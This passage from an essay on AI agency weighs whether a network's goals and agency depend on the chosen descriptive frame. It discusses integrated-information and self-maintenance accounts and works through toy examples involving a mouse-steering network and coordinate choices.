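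The opposing view is that a system's own causal structure singles out the right variables. Albantakis and colleagues, for example, use Φ to determine a system's border and scale from the strength of its internal constraints. *A Matter of Time* (2026) gives a biological version. It grounds agency in self-maintenance, since an organism has to rebuild the structures that hold it together as they decay. On this account, an agent also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of the future.

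This gives a reason to prefer the variables that the system must maintain to survive. But it would probably exclude most trained networks from counting as agents, because their weights do not decay while they run and do not need rebuilding. A network could then contain an elaborate search in pursuit of a harmful goal and still not be an agent. The theory also specifies the scale at which it describes a system, so its verdict is still relative to a chosen level of description.

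The case for frame-dependence shows convincingly that several frames are possible, but its claim that the choice between them is arbitrary is harder to accept. Its argument about causal variables, for instance, establishes that in some cases two plausible choices give opposite verdicts, but not that this happens in every case or that the two choices are equally good. The paper itself treats how to choose a frame defensibly as an open problem.

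Two frames can also lead to different verdicts on the same facts. Moving a layer from one state to another has the same effect on the output however we describe the layer. In the lamp example, changing c while holding l fixed never changes where the mouse goes. In the misleading coordinates, the same change raises the first coordinate and lowers the second by the same amount, and it still has no effect. The two descriptions differ only in which change counts as "changing the goal".

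In that case we have a reason to choose between the descriptions, because the network's later weights act on l and not c. A researcher can see from the weights that c appears to steer the mouse only because of the choice of coordinates. We have no such reason with the toy network that compares the worth of left and right. It computes y − x and checks the sign, which is both a reflex to a difference and a choice of the better option, so no further experiment on that network would favour one description over the other.
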